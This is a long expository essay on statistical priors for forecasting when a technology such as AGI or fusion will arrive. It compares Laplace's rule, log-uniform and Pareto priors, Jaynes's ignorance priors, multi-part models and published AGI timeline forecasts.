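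The case α = 1 is the continuous version of Laplace's rule. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report for the research group Epoch AI, derives it using an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. A colleague treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. In general, after time T without the event, the chance that it does not occur for a further time t is 1/(1 + t/T).

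After 64 years without AGI, this gives a 1/(1 + 16/64), or 80%, chance of 16 more years without success, so the chance of AGI in that time is the same 20% as before. The formula does not depend on trial length, but it is still as optimistic as Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

Their derivation also shows that α = 1 is a choice. They prefer a different prior over the hazard, one that gives the same answer in any unit of time. But if the event has never happened, that prior gives a 100% chance that it never will, so they add one virtual success, which sets α to 1. Adding half a virtual success would give α = 0.5 and a much longer expected wait. The record contains no successes for a technology that nobody has built, so the forecaster has to base α on something else.

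Davidson also rejects a pure Pareto distribution for the early years of a field. With any fixed α, a second year of research that follows one failed year has the same chance of success as the 30 years that follow 30 failed ones. The chance should be much lower for the second year of a new field. Davidson's version avoids this problem because N acts like earlier failed effort. Setting N = 300 and v = 1 is like adding 299 years of failure before the first real year. The chance of success during the next doubling of research time is then 0.3% after one year, 15% after 64 years and 33% after 300, and it approaches the 50% of the pure Pareto.

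### How the Pareto differs from the log-uniform prior

Like the log-uniform prior, a Pareto distribution keeps its general shape after failure. Cook explains in *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* that it becomes another Pareto distribution with the same α and a later starting point. But failure uses up part of the log-uniform prior's finite range, while the range of the Pareto distribution remains infinite.

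In the earlier example, a technology cost between $100 million and $10 trillion, with a 20% chance for each tenfold range. A Pareto distribution that starts at $100 million and also gives a 20% chance to the first tenfold range, up to $1 billion, has an α of about 0.097. Beyond $1 billion, the two distributions give different probabilities.

| Total spent without success | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds, log-uniform | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds, Pareto | Median total cost, log-uniform | Median total cost, Pareto |
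|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 20% | $32 billion | $130 billion |
| $10 billion | 33% | 20% | $320 billion | $13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 20% | $3.2 trillion | $1,300 trillion |

After $1 trillion of failure, both forecasts look unreasonable. The first forecaster is certain of success because of an upper bound that may have been a guess. The Pareto forecaster still gives the next tenfold increase in spending a one-in-five chance of success, as if $1 trillion of failed work were no evidence about whether the problem was within reach. This forecaster avoids false certainty, but only by placing a third of the original probability on costs above $10 trillion.

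With a larger α, the tail holds less probability, but success becomes very likely early on. In Davidson's example, a forecaster estimating the computation needed to build AGI knows that 10²⁰ operations will not be enough and is 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ will. If each tenfold increase is a trial and v is 1, the beta-geometric distribution puts more than half of the probability below 10²³. A flat prior that spread the same 90% evenly over the range would have its median at about 10³¹. Raising the confidence in 10⁴⁰ from 90% to 95% moves the beta-geometric median down to about 10²¹. Davidson recommends the log-uniform prior for forecasters who have a real reason to believe in an upper limit.

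The average effort needed is even less useful with a Pareto distribution than with a box. It is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, which includes Davidson's whole preferred range for v. Even at α = 1.1, it is 11 times the effort so far. Ord warns that such averages depend on outcomes far beyond any data, and considers medians safer. A planner can still use the Pareto to estimate the chance that a given amount of effort will be enough, since that calculation doesn't involve the far tail.

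### The Lindy effect

A Pareto prior implies that the longer a problem has gone unsolved, the longer it will probably stay unsolved. Statisticians call this pattern the Lindy effect, and people have discussed it mostly when predicting how long existing things will last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers. The writer Nassim Taleb gave the example that a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40.

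Ord points out that "another 40" can mean two incompatible things. It can mean that the median remaining life always equals the current age, which requires α = 1, or that the average does, which requires α = 2. With α = 2, the median remaining life is 41% of the current age, and with α = 0.5 it is three times the current age. A forecaster who says that a problem unsolved for 60 years will probably take another 60 is therefore assuming a particular α, perhaps without noticing.

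Ord shows that if someone applies the rule "as long again" to every member of a population, once in each year of each member's life, half of the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the distribution of lifespans. This holds even for people, although the rule gives a baby a few more months and a 90-year-old another 90 years. Balanced errors can therefore make the rule look better supported than it is. They don't show that lifespans follow a Pareto distribution, and individual estimates can still be badly wrong. For research problems, the result also assumes that somebody eventually solves them all.

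The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived a Pareto distribution with α = 1 from an unbounded log-uniform prior over a thing's total lifespan. Observing that it has already lasted for a time t₀ rules out every shorter lifespan, but the remaining prior is still flat on a logarithmic scale and has infinite area. Gott also assumed that the observer arrives at a random moment in the thing's life. An age of exactly t₀ is then less likely if the total lifespan is longer, so the weight on each lifespan t is multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/t. The threshold model does not include this reweighting, because failure leaves the relative odds of the remaining difficulties unchanged. A forecaster who applies Gott's argument to research has to believe they are seeing the program at a random point in its life.

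### Forecasting when the path becomes clear

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution to forecast when the remaining path to AGI would become clear. In a passage quoted in MIRI's announcement, they compared this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway instead of when it takes off.

The choice of event avoids a weakness of decaying priors. A Pareto distribution always gives the next year a higher chance than any later year, which is implausible when the finished technology is clearly several steps away. Davidson suggests the same approach for a Mars colony. People can rule out a colony in the next few years because the preparations would be visible, but they might still use a decaying prior to predict when clear signs of one will appear.

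Fallenstein and Mennen supported the Pareto distribution partly with an argument from Laplace's rule and an unknown constant hazard. According to an abstract of the paper, their model gave a 13% chance that the taxiing would begin within 30 years. If the count starts in 1956, this implies an α of about one third. The chance of success would then be 21% over the next doubling of elapsed time, and would take about 400 years to reach 50%.

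They concluded that people should emphasise short-term strategies much more under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed distribution with the same median. A normal distribution centred 400 years ahead, with a standard deviation of 150 years, would put less than 1% of its probability in the first 30 years, whereas the Pareto distribution puts 13% there. Someone who knows only that the median is 400 years away would greatly underestimate the near-term risk.

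These priors change very slowly as time passes, and progress in AI doesn't change them at all. Five more years without AGI would lower Davidson's central estimate of its annual chance from 1/364 to 1/369. By contrast, Ord notes in a later essay on AI timelines that in one five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five.

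## Can ignorance justify one prior over another?

Cotton-Barratt defends the log-uniform prior as a convenient approximation to a wide, smooth curve. A bolder defence is that anyone with no idea of a problem's scale must use it, because every other prior assumes some knowledge of the scale. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed such a prior in the 1930s, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes later tried to show that complete ignorance requires it.

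### The argument from units

*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) starts from the rule that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about what a technology will cost, and one counts in dollars and the other in cents. Neither unit carries any information about the cost, so both should draw the same probability curve.

Let f(D) be the density of the first forecaster's prior, meaning the probability per dollar for difficulties close to D. A difficulty of D dollars is aD cents, where a is 100. Converting the curve to cents stretches every interval to a times its length, so the density falls to f(D)/a. If the second forecaster's curve is also f, then

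f(aD) = f(D)/a

The same must hold for any other unit, and so for any a. Setting D to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is a constant divided by the difficulty, which is the log-uniform prior without its bounds. The weight between x and y is then proportional to ln(y/x), so every tenfold range gets the same weight.

Jeffreys had recommended 1/D for a different reason, which is that a forecaster who uses it for a quantity is also using it for any power of that quantity, such as its square or cube. Jaynes considered this a step in the right direction, but pointed out that it does not extend to more general changes of variable. He also argued that 1/D suits only those positive quantities for which a change of scale leaves the problem the same.

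The argument from units singles out 1/D only if the two forecasters' curves must match exactly, including the constant in front, as Jaynes requires. A constant multiplier doesn't change how much likelier one range of difficulties is than another, so if the forecasters only need to agree about that, any power of D will do. The Pareto distribution meets this weaker requirement for every α, since its density is proportional to 1/D^(1+α). That is why it always gives the next doubling of effort the same chance of success. To single out 1/D under the weaker requirement, the forecaster must also assume that costs around $1 million and costs around $1 trillion deserve equal weight, which is very nearly the conclusion the argument was supposed to reach.

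### A prior that adds up to infinity

Without bounds, the 1/D curve isn't a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite. Effort already spent without success sets the lower bound, but the upper bound still has to be chosen. Under a log-uniform prior, the next tenfold increase in effort has a 33% chance of success if three orders of magnitude remain, 10% if ten remain and 1% if a hundred remain. With no upper bound, the chance is zero for any finite increase. The forecast therefore depends on the upper bound, and ignorance gives no basis for choosing one. A Pareto distribution needs no upper bound because it makes each tenfold range less likely than the last, but that is also a claim about the problem.

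Jaynes accepted that complete ignorance of scale is an idealization. No practical problem stays equivalent when its scale changes from an atom to a galaxy, so people always know something about scale. Jaynes held that the 1/D form still applies within the range where they are ignorant. This seems a fair defence of the form, but the forecaster still has to find the range from other knowledge.

Repeated trials raise a similar difficulty. Jaynes imagines a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound and sees one sample dissolve in water. The chemist will conclude that the rest would dissolve too, yet Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance. For complete ignorance about a chance of success p, Jaynes derives a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. If every trial so far has failed, the total weight is still infinite and nearly all of it is at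 zero, so a forecaster reasoning like the chemist would conclude that the technology will never work.

Jaynes therefore reads Laplace's flat prior as the view of someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. A forecaster who applies Laplace's rule to an unbuilt technology assumes that it can be built. Jaynes never regarded the general problem of translating prior information into probabilities as solved. A chapter of his later textbook, *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), calls this translation the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

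### Indifferent about what?

The argument from units refines an older idea, the principle of indifference, under which people assign equal probabilities to alternatives when they know of no reason to favour one. The principle works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but it can give conflicting probabilities for continuous quantities, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows.

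The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone indifferent about side length gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube's side is under half a foot. Such a cube has faces of under a quarter of a square foot, so someone indifferent about area gives the same event a 1/4 chance. Someone indifferent about volume gives it a 1/8 chance.

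The same problem arises for research effort. In the earlier example of a technology that will cost between $100 million and $10 trillion, a forecaster could spread probability evenly over the cost, its logarithm, or its reciprocal, which measures how much of the technology a dollar buys. The reciprocal is a natural choice for anyone who thinks about the productivity of research.

| The forecaster spreads probability evenly over | Median cost | Chance that $10 billion is enough | If it is not, chance that $100 billion is enough |
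|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 trillion | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Logarithm of cost | $32 billion | 40% | 33% |
| Reciprocal of cost | $200 million | 99% | 90% |

All three forecasters know only the same two bounds, yet their medians differ by a factor of 25,000. If D has no upper limit, indifference about 1/D gives a Pareto distribution over D with α = 1, and indifference about 1/D^α gives the Pareto distribution for any other α. A forecaster can therefore present any Pareto prior as pure ignorance about some quantity.

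Jeffreys's point about powers partly solves this problem. If the cubes' sides are between a tenth of a foot and one foot long, a log-uniform prior gives a 70% chance that the side is under half a foot, whether the forecaster works with length, area or volume. Similarly, a log-uniform prior over cost is also log-uniform over the reciprocal of cost. This is an advantage over the flat priors in the table.

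The argument from units does not help us choose between measuring effort in money and measuring it in time, however, because budgets often grow exponentially. Suppose a field has spent $10 billion in ten years and its total spending grows by 10% a year. The total will reach $100 billion in about 24 years and $10 trillion in about 72. A log-uniform prior over costs from $10 billion to $10 trillion gives a 33% chance of success in the first 24 years. A log-uniform prior over the field's age at success, covering the same 72 years, gives 58%. The argument supports both priors equally, because neither forecast changes if we switch from dollars to cents or from years to months.

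### Bertrand's paradox and Jaynes's reply

The cube factory is a simpler version of a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed and its angle is random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

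Jaynes argued that the puzzle has a single answer. Since the circle's size and position are not given, the answer should not depend on them. He concluded that the answer is 1/2, and got results consistent with this by throwing long straws at a circle drawn on the floor.

Requiring that the answer not depend on the circle's size makes the density proportional to a power of the distance from the centre, but doesn't determine which power. Jaynes fixed the power by also requiring that the answer stay the same when the circle moves. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) argues that what it means to move the circle depends on how one imagines the chords being picked. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by imagining different procedures.

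The problem is worse for forecasts of research effort. Effort has a natural zero, so there is no obvious counterpart to sliding the circle that would fix the power. There is also no counterpart to throwing straws, because nobody picks the difficulty of fusion by a repeatable procedure, so no experiment can show which kind of indifference was right.

Where experiments are possible, they have sometimes contradicted intuition. Physicists can count the arrangements of a group of particles in several ways and then treat the arrangements as equally likely. They could not have worked out from ignorance alone which way fits which particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one way fits photons, another fits electrons, and a third fits no known particle.

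### Should humility make a forecast later?

A related argument about AI timelines appeals to humility instead of units. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fictional character called Humbali criticizes Yudkowsky for expecting AGI well before 2050, the median in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Humbali says that Yudkowsky has assigned more probability to each of the years before 2050, which gives his forecast a lower entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Humbali concludes that because Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread out his forecast and move its median later.

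Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who claimed to know nothing else might expect it to take about 50,000 more. That forecast is extremely spread out, but it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who said so would sound overconfident. He then proposes that a median of about 30 years reflects as much uncertainty as anyone could realistically have, and that everyone should move their estimates towards it. Yudkowsky thinks this treats one guess among many as the standard for all the others.

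One reader replied in the comments that the right correction depends on the likely mistake. Forecasters who have overlooked possibilities should ask what those possibilities probably have in common, while those who have miscalculated should move back towards what they believed before the calculation, which need not be the most spread-out distribution available. Forecasters should already allow for errors in their reasoning, so they should change a forecast on being told "you might be wrong" only if this points to something they missed.

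In a note on the dialogue, the researcher David Dalrymple identified the mathematical error. Entropy is defined only relative to a chosen measure, which specifies which intervals count as equally large. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly over a technology taking 10 to 100 years, and another spreads it evenly over 1,000 to 1,200 years. Measured in years, the second forecast has higher entropy because it covers 200 years instead of 90. On a logarithmic scale, the first has higher entropy because it covers an order of magnitude, while the second covers less than a tenth of one.

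Without an end date, no forecast has maximum entropy, because the probability can always be spread more thinly over more years. Dalrymple considers imposing an absurdly distant end date and treating all the years before it alike, like the cards in a shuffled deck. But reversing the order of the years changes the forecasting problem, whereas swapping cards in a shuffled deck leaves an equivalent deck. Jaynes had made the underlying point in 1968. If a forecaster knows only the bounds, maximizing entropy returns the measure the forecaster started with.

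Widening a forecast can also move its median earlier. Suppose one forecaster puts the cost of a technology between $100 million and $1 billion and another between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, both with log-uniform priors. Their medians are about $320 million and $3.2 trillion. If both adopt the whole range from $100 million to $10 trillion out of humility, they both end up with a median of about $32 billion, which is a hundred times higher than the first forecaster's original median and a hundred times lower than the second's. Humbali's conclusion follows only if people should fall back on a distribution with a later median than their own, and his only argument for that is his own opinion and those of his friends.

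### Evidence for width

Davidson responds to these problems by distrusting priors that are supposed to contain no information. Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about the first years of AGI research, and so is at least one alternative. Davidson finds that replacing the rule's flat prior over p with another standard choice, also named after Jeffreys, only lowers the chance of success within ten years from 91% to 82%.

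Davidson looks instead to reference classes, such as technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. These lead to a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 a year. Davidson thinks it would be hard to defend a figure above 1/50 or below 1/3,000. That range is still sixtyfold, but it excludes the 50% that Laplace's rule assumes.

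Using reference classes still requires choosing a scale. Davidson measures calendar time in years but researcher-years in percentage increases, because only percentages reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort required. With central inputs, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4% using calendar time and 8% using researcher-years.

In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026, Ord gives a different reason for a broad distribution, which is that experts on AI persistently disagree. A forecaster with a narrow distribution must believe that equally well-informed people have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. Many of these experts are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, gave a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from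 2027 to after 2050.

This argument rests on evidence about how reliable forecasters are, so it avoids the puzzles about indifference. Its weakness is that experts read one another's work and can all be wrong in the same direction. Ord cites surveys in which AI researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. If a whole field can move that far in a year, the spread of opinion at any one time may understate the real uncertainty.

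Ord's argument about disagreement also doesn't settle the shape of the distribution. He forecasts when AI will both be capable of taking over the world if misaligned and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, twelve years after the essay, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A log-uniform prior with the same 80% interval would have a median of about 17 years. Someone could accept everything Ord writes about disagreement and still prefer the later median.

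The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers think someone in complete ignorance should not hold a single prior, but a whole set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 100%, or none at all. For the technology in the table, a set containing just those three priors puts the chance that $10 billion is enough anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. This wide range reflects how little the bounds reveal. Spending the $10 billion without success would do little to bring the priors together, because failure leaves the relative odds of the remaining difficulties unchanged under every prior. The chance that $100 billion is enough would still range from 1% to 90%.

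A set of priors is more useful if the forecaster has a reason to exclude some of them. Ord warns that uncertainty about timelines does not entitle a government minister to plan for whichever credible date is most convenient. Nor does it entitle a forecaster to pick a favourite prior from a set. One way to narrow the choice is Cotton-Barratt's test for radical uncertainty, which allows at most 30% probability on any tenfold range. The test rules out a uniform prior over cost, which puts 90% of the probability on costs above $1 trillion, and a uniform prior over the reciprocal of cost, which puts 90% on costs below $1 billion.

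A log-uniform prior passes the test if it covers at least three and a third orders of magnitude. So do a Pareto distribution with an α of up to about 0.15 and many wide, smooth, hump-shaped distributions. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude therefore has good reason to use a wide prior, but ignorance alone gives them no reason to prefer one of these shapes to another. Davidson's central prior over calendar years fails the test because it gives a 52% chance that AGI takes between 100 and 1,000 years of research. This doesn't count against the prior if its reference classes are sound, since they are meant to make the forecaster less ignorant.

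## Technologies with several parts, several routes or visible progress

The threshold model treats a technology as one problem with one difficulty, but many technologies have several parts that must all work, and others can be reached by more than one route. At the start of the running example, switching from a log-uniform to a Pareto prior raised the median effort required about fourfold. Modeling the technology as having three parts or three routes can raise or lower the median about thirtyfold.

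### When every part has to work

Suppose the technology in the running example has three essential parts, and the forecaster gives each one a log-uniform prior from $100 million to $10 trillion. Let u be the fraction of that logarithmic range that spending has covered, so u is 0.2 at $1 billion and 0.4 at $10 billion. If a funder spends the same amount on each part, each has a chance u of being finished. If the three difficulties are independent, the chance that all three are finished is u³. That chance reaches 50% when u is 0.79, or about $900 billion per part, compared with $32 billion for a single threshold.

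The $0.9 trillion is the median cost of the most expensive part, which usually makes up most of the total. If that part costs $0.9 trillion, the other two together add about a fifth to the total on average. The most expensive part has a 51% chance of costing over ten times as much as the next one. Cotton-Barratt likewise warns that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, in which case solving the others helps very little.

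The higher median is justified only if the forecaster's prior describes a single part. A prior based on how long whole technologies took already accounts for their having several parts. Davidson makes this point about AGI, for which he chose a low first-trial probability partly because it seemed to require many separate achievements.

### When any route will do

Now suppose any one of three routes would be enough to produce the technology. With the same prior for each route, the chance that all three fail is (1 − u)³, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − u)³. This reaches 50% when u is 0.21, which corresponds to spending about $1 billion per route. A funder who pays for all three will have spent about $3 billion by then, a tenth of the single-threshold median.

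| Spent on each part or route | One threshold | Three parts, all needed | Three routes, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | 0.8% | 49% |
| $10 billion | 40% | 6% | 78% |
| $100 billion | 60% | 22% | 94% |
| $1 trillion | 80% | 51% | 99% |

Both formulas assume that the difficulties of the parts or routes are independent. If the three parts are hard for the same reason and so have the same difficulty, the median falls back to $32 billion per part. If all three routes depend on the same missing material, having three is little better than having one. Positive correlation therefore moves both forecasts back towards the forecast for a single threshold.

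If a technology has three parts and three independent routes to each part, the median is about $11 billion per route, or at most $100 billion for all nine routes. A forecaster who counted the parts but overlooked the alternative routes would put the median at $0.9 trillion per part.

### Steps in sequence

Davidson tested how much the number of parts matters for AGI, counting effort in calendar years and keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25% throughout. If AGI has three parts, each needs a first-trial probability of 1/60, compared with 1/300 when AGI is treated as a single whole. The chance of finishing all three parts in the first year is then 1 in 216,000. Davidson finds this low starting probability more realistic, since AGI seems more likely to have arrived in 1970 than in 1957.

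The annual chance of success starts lower in the models with several parts but overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. For someone who knows only that AGI did not exist by 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises slightly with the number of parts because adding parts shifts the fixed 25% from the first decades to later ones.

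Davidson also simulated steps that researchers must complete in order, at most one a year. This keeps the chance of success low for longer. With ten steps, the chance takes about 50 years to overtake that of the simple model, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two of each other.

They agree because the forecaster knows only that the work is unfinished, not how many steps remain. In the running example, suppose funders have spent $10 billion on each of the three parts and the technology still doesn't work.

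| Parts still unfinished | Probability of this case | Chance that a tenfold increase in spending finishes them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 33% |
| Two | 46% | 11% |
| Three | 23% | 4% |

Overall, a tenfold increase has a 16% chance of success, about half the 33% for a single threshold. Nearly two thirds of that 16% comes from the case where only one part is left.

Someone who can see how many parts remain may reach a very different forecast. In an appendix, Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each part separately. If one part is known to be unsolved after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three are, the chance is 0.8% by 2036 but 22% by 2120. The figures for three unsolved parts are the same whether there were three parts to begin with or a thousand, of which researchers have solved 997. The forecaster learns nothing from the 997 successes because Davidson treats the parts as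 independent, an assumption he considers fairly unrealistic.

The close agreement also depends on fixing the chance of success in the first 100 years. A forecaster could instead fix a low chance for the first 500 years and assume a hundred independent parts, which would make success in the first century very unlikely. Davidson gives this view some weight but thinks it unreasonable to be confident in it.

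### Ten steps to 2043

Other forecasters estimate a probability for each step directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that is deployed at scale and does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier steps.

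| Step | Chance by 2043, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
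| No derailment by a depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and the five technical steps alone multiply to about 1%. The lowest factor, 16%, comes from a wide prior over orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the computing power of the human brain and put an 80% probability on AGI needing between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times that amount. They also judged that existing hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

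Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low result even if the forecaster only moderately doubts each one. Ten steps at 58% each give 0.4%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this danger and cited the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with even odds at each. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has better than even odds at the sixth.

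They argued that they had avoided this mistake. For example, they gave 46% for chips and electricity, much higher than they would have given without assuming success at the earlier steps. They had also kept the steps general enough to cover many technical routes. Nearly the same list gave 41% for 2100, which they took as evidence that the method did not guarantee a low answer.

Critics replied that most of the steps were not strictly necessary. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and more capable AI can compensate for worse robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average. That chance may be a half, but multiplying the chances that each quantity exceeds its own average gives 1/32. Using conditional probabilities doesn't solve this, because the sum can be large even when some of its terms are small.

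This objection seems right about the list as a whole but less so about the 16%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders let software and hardware compensate for each other in that estimate. Critics also pointed out that the list included ways a war could delay AGI but not ways a war could speed it up. The largest omitted route was AI that automates research and then helps complete the remaining steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered this route and thought it unlikely to matter in time, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips had all helped improve themselves without causing a sudden acceleration.

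The deadline is still 17 years away, but several trends have gone against the forecast since it was made. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected growth in AI spending to slow as each tenfold increase became harder to finance. According to Epoch AI data listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, a tenfold increase in about two years.

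Algorithms have also improved quickly. According to a passage from the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two forecasts based on computation, one by Ajeya Cotra and a later one by Davidson, were roughly right about spending and the price of computation. But algorithms progressed at 200% a year, far faster than either forecast had assumed. If that rate continued, algorithms alone would improve efficiency a thousandfold in a little over six years, which is the kind of compensation between steps that the critics had in mind.

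The later of those two forecasts, published in 2023, had a median of 2043 for AGI, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 0.4% chance of AGI by that year. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even that median now feels late. In January 2026, a forecaster in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gave a median of 2035. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with the 0.4% estimate, which also requires AI to be cheap and widely deployed in robots. But the gap is too large to treat the low product as a neutral starting point.

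### Evidence beyond failure

The simplest extra evidence is that success is not imminent. A reader of Davidson's report in 2021 who was sure, from looking at existing AI systems, that AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance. This lowers the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Most of the drop would occur even if every year had the same chance of success, because this removes five of the 16 years.

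The same method works for money. Suppose the single-threshold technology in the running example has already cost $10 billion, and researchers can see that the next $10 billion will not be enough. The forecaster then starts the box at $20 billion. The chance of success by $100 billion falls from 33% to 26%, and the median total cost rises from about $320 billion to $450 billion.

A measured trend towards a known target may make the wide prior unnecessary. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough for people to predict when it would pass a given level. The forecaster needs to know the target, the distance already covered and the rate of progress.

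Part of the fusion problem has this form. Researchers track the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. The target is the value at which the fuel keeps itself hot, which is set by physics. If one type of machine has reached a tenth of the target and its best result doubles every five years, it would reach the target in about 17 years. Even if the doubling time could be anywhere from three to ten years, the range is only 10 to 33 years.

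To turn such a trend into an estimate of effort, the forecaster also has to know how progress responds to spending. Suppose $10 billion has brought the measure to a tenth of its target. If progress is proportional to total spending, the total needed is $100 billion. If progress grows only with the square root of total spending, the total needed is $1 trillion. These estimates still differ by a factor of ten, but that is a narrower range than the three orders of magnitude left in the original prior.

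The triple product measures only the physics of the fuel, but a plant that sells electricity at a profit also needs durable materials, a fuel supply and affordable construction. A forecaster can return to the model with several parts and narrow the prior for just one of them. If one of three parts is certain to cost less than $100 billion, the median cost of the most expensive part falls from about $900 billion to $300 billion, and the forecast still depends mostly on the two parts that nobody can measure.

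Other problems give no sign of partial progress. Checking more even numbers against the Goldbach conjecture, for example, does not show how close anyone is to a proof. Failed attempts at a proof may rule out particular methods, but they do not show how much effort remains, so the forecaster has little reason to narrow the prior.

Self-driving cars show how visible progress can mislead when nobody knows how much work the last part will take. Early demonstrations persuaded forecasters that a reliable car was a few years away, but handling rare situations turned out to be much harder than ordinary driving. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded 31 predictions made between 1940 and 2023 of when the cars would arrive, and judged 27 too optimistic and left the other four open. They chose the predictions themselves and assumed that many of them meant widespread use, so the count isn't a general failure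 rate. They noted that some predictions would have been correct if test vehicles and pilot taxi services counted.

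## From effort to dates in forecasts of transformative AI

To turn a prior over effort into dates, a forecaster must also estimate how fast effort will grow. Most of the recent AI forecasts measure effort in compute, the computation used to train a single system. Many multiply this by the gains from better algorithms to get effective compute. Effective compute has grown so quickly that even a small chance of success per order of magnitude becomes a substantial chance per year.

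### From orders of magnitude to years

For a log-uniform prior, the conversion takes one multiplication:

chance per year = chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude covered per year

If two forecasters each spread their probability evenly over the same 20 orders of magnitude of effort, each order of magnitude gets 5%. The first expects the input to grow 3.6-fold a year, which covers 0.56 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6) and gives a chance of success of about 2.8% a year. The second expects it to grow 10.7-fold, which covers 1.03 orders of magnitude and gives about 5.1% a year. The first forecaster reaches even odds after 18 years and the second after about ten, although they agree about how hard the problem is.

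These are the chances at the outset. After five orders of magnitude without success, the chance of success in each remaining one rises from 5% to 6.7%.

With a constant budget, the yearly chance of success is tiny. After ten years, the eleventh year adds a tenth to total spending, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 0.2%. After 50 years, one more year gives a chance of about 0.04%. Only exponential growth in the input keeps the yearly chance from shrinking, and spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. A training budget of $1 billion that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach $1 trillion in under eight years.

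Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year for six years and only 1.8-fold a year after that. Judged from the start, the chance of success is 5% in each of the first six years and about 1.25% in each later year. The total chance of success now reaches 50% after 22 years instead of ten. The chance of success in a given year, if all earlier years have failed, drops from 6.7% in the sixth year to 1.8% in the seventh. The forecast therefore has a block of probability in the first six years and a long, thin tail after that, even though the prior over effort is flat.

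### Davidson's three counts of effort

Davidson applied decaying priors to three measures of effort toward AGI. The simplest measure is calendar years since 1956, which gives the 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 calculated earlier. But a year then counts the same whether a hundred people work on AI or ten thousand do. The second measure is therefore researcher-years, and each 1% rise in the running total counts as one trial.

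Davidson justifies the percentages with a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = δ · L · A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes research easier and negative if it makes research harder. If φ is below 1, A ends up proportional to a constant power of total researcher-years, so each 1% rise in the total improves the technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson rules out higher values because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

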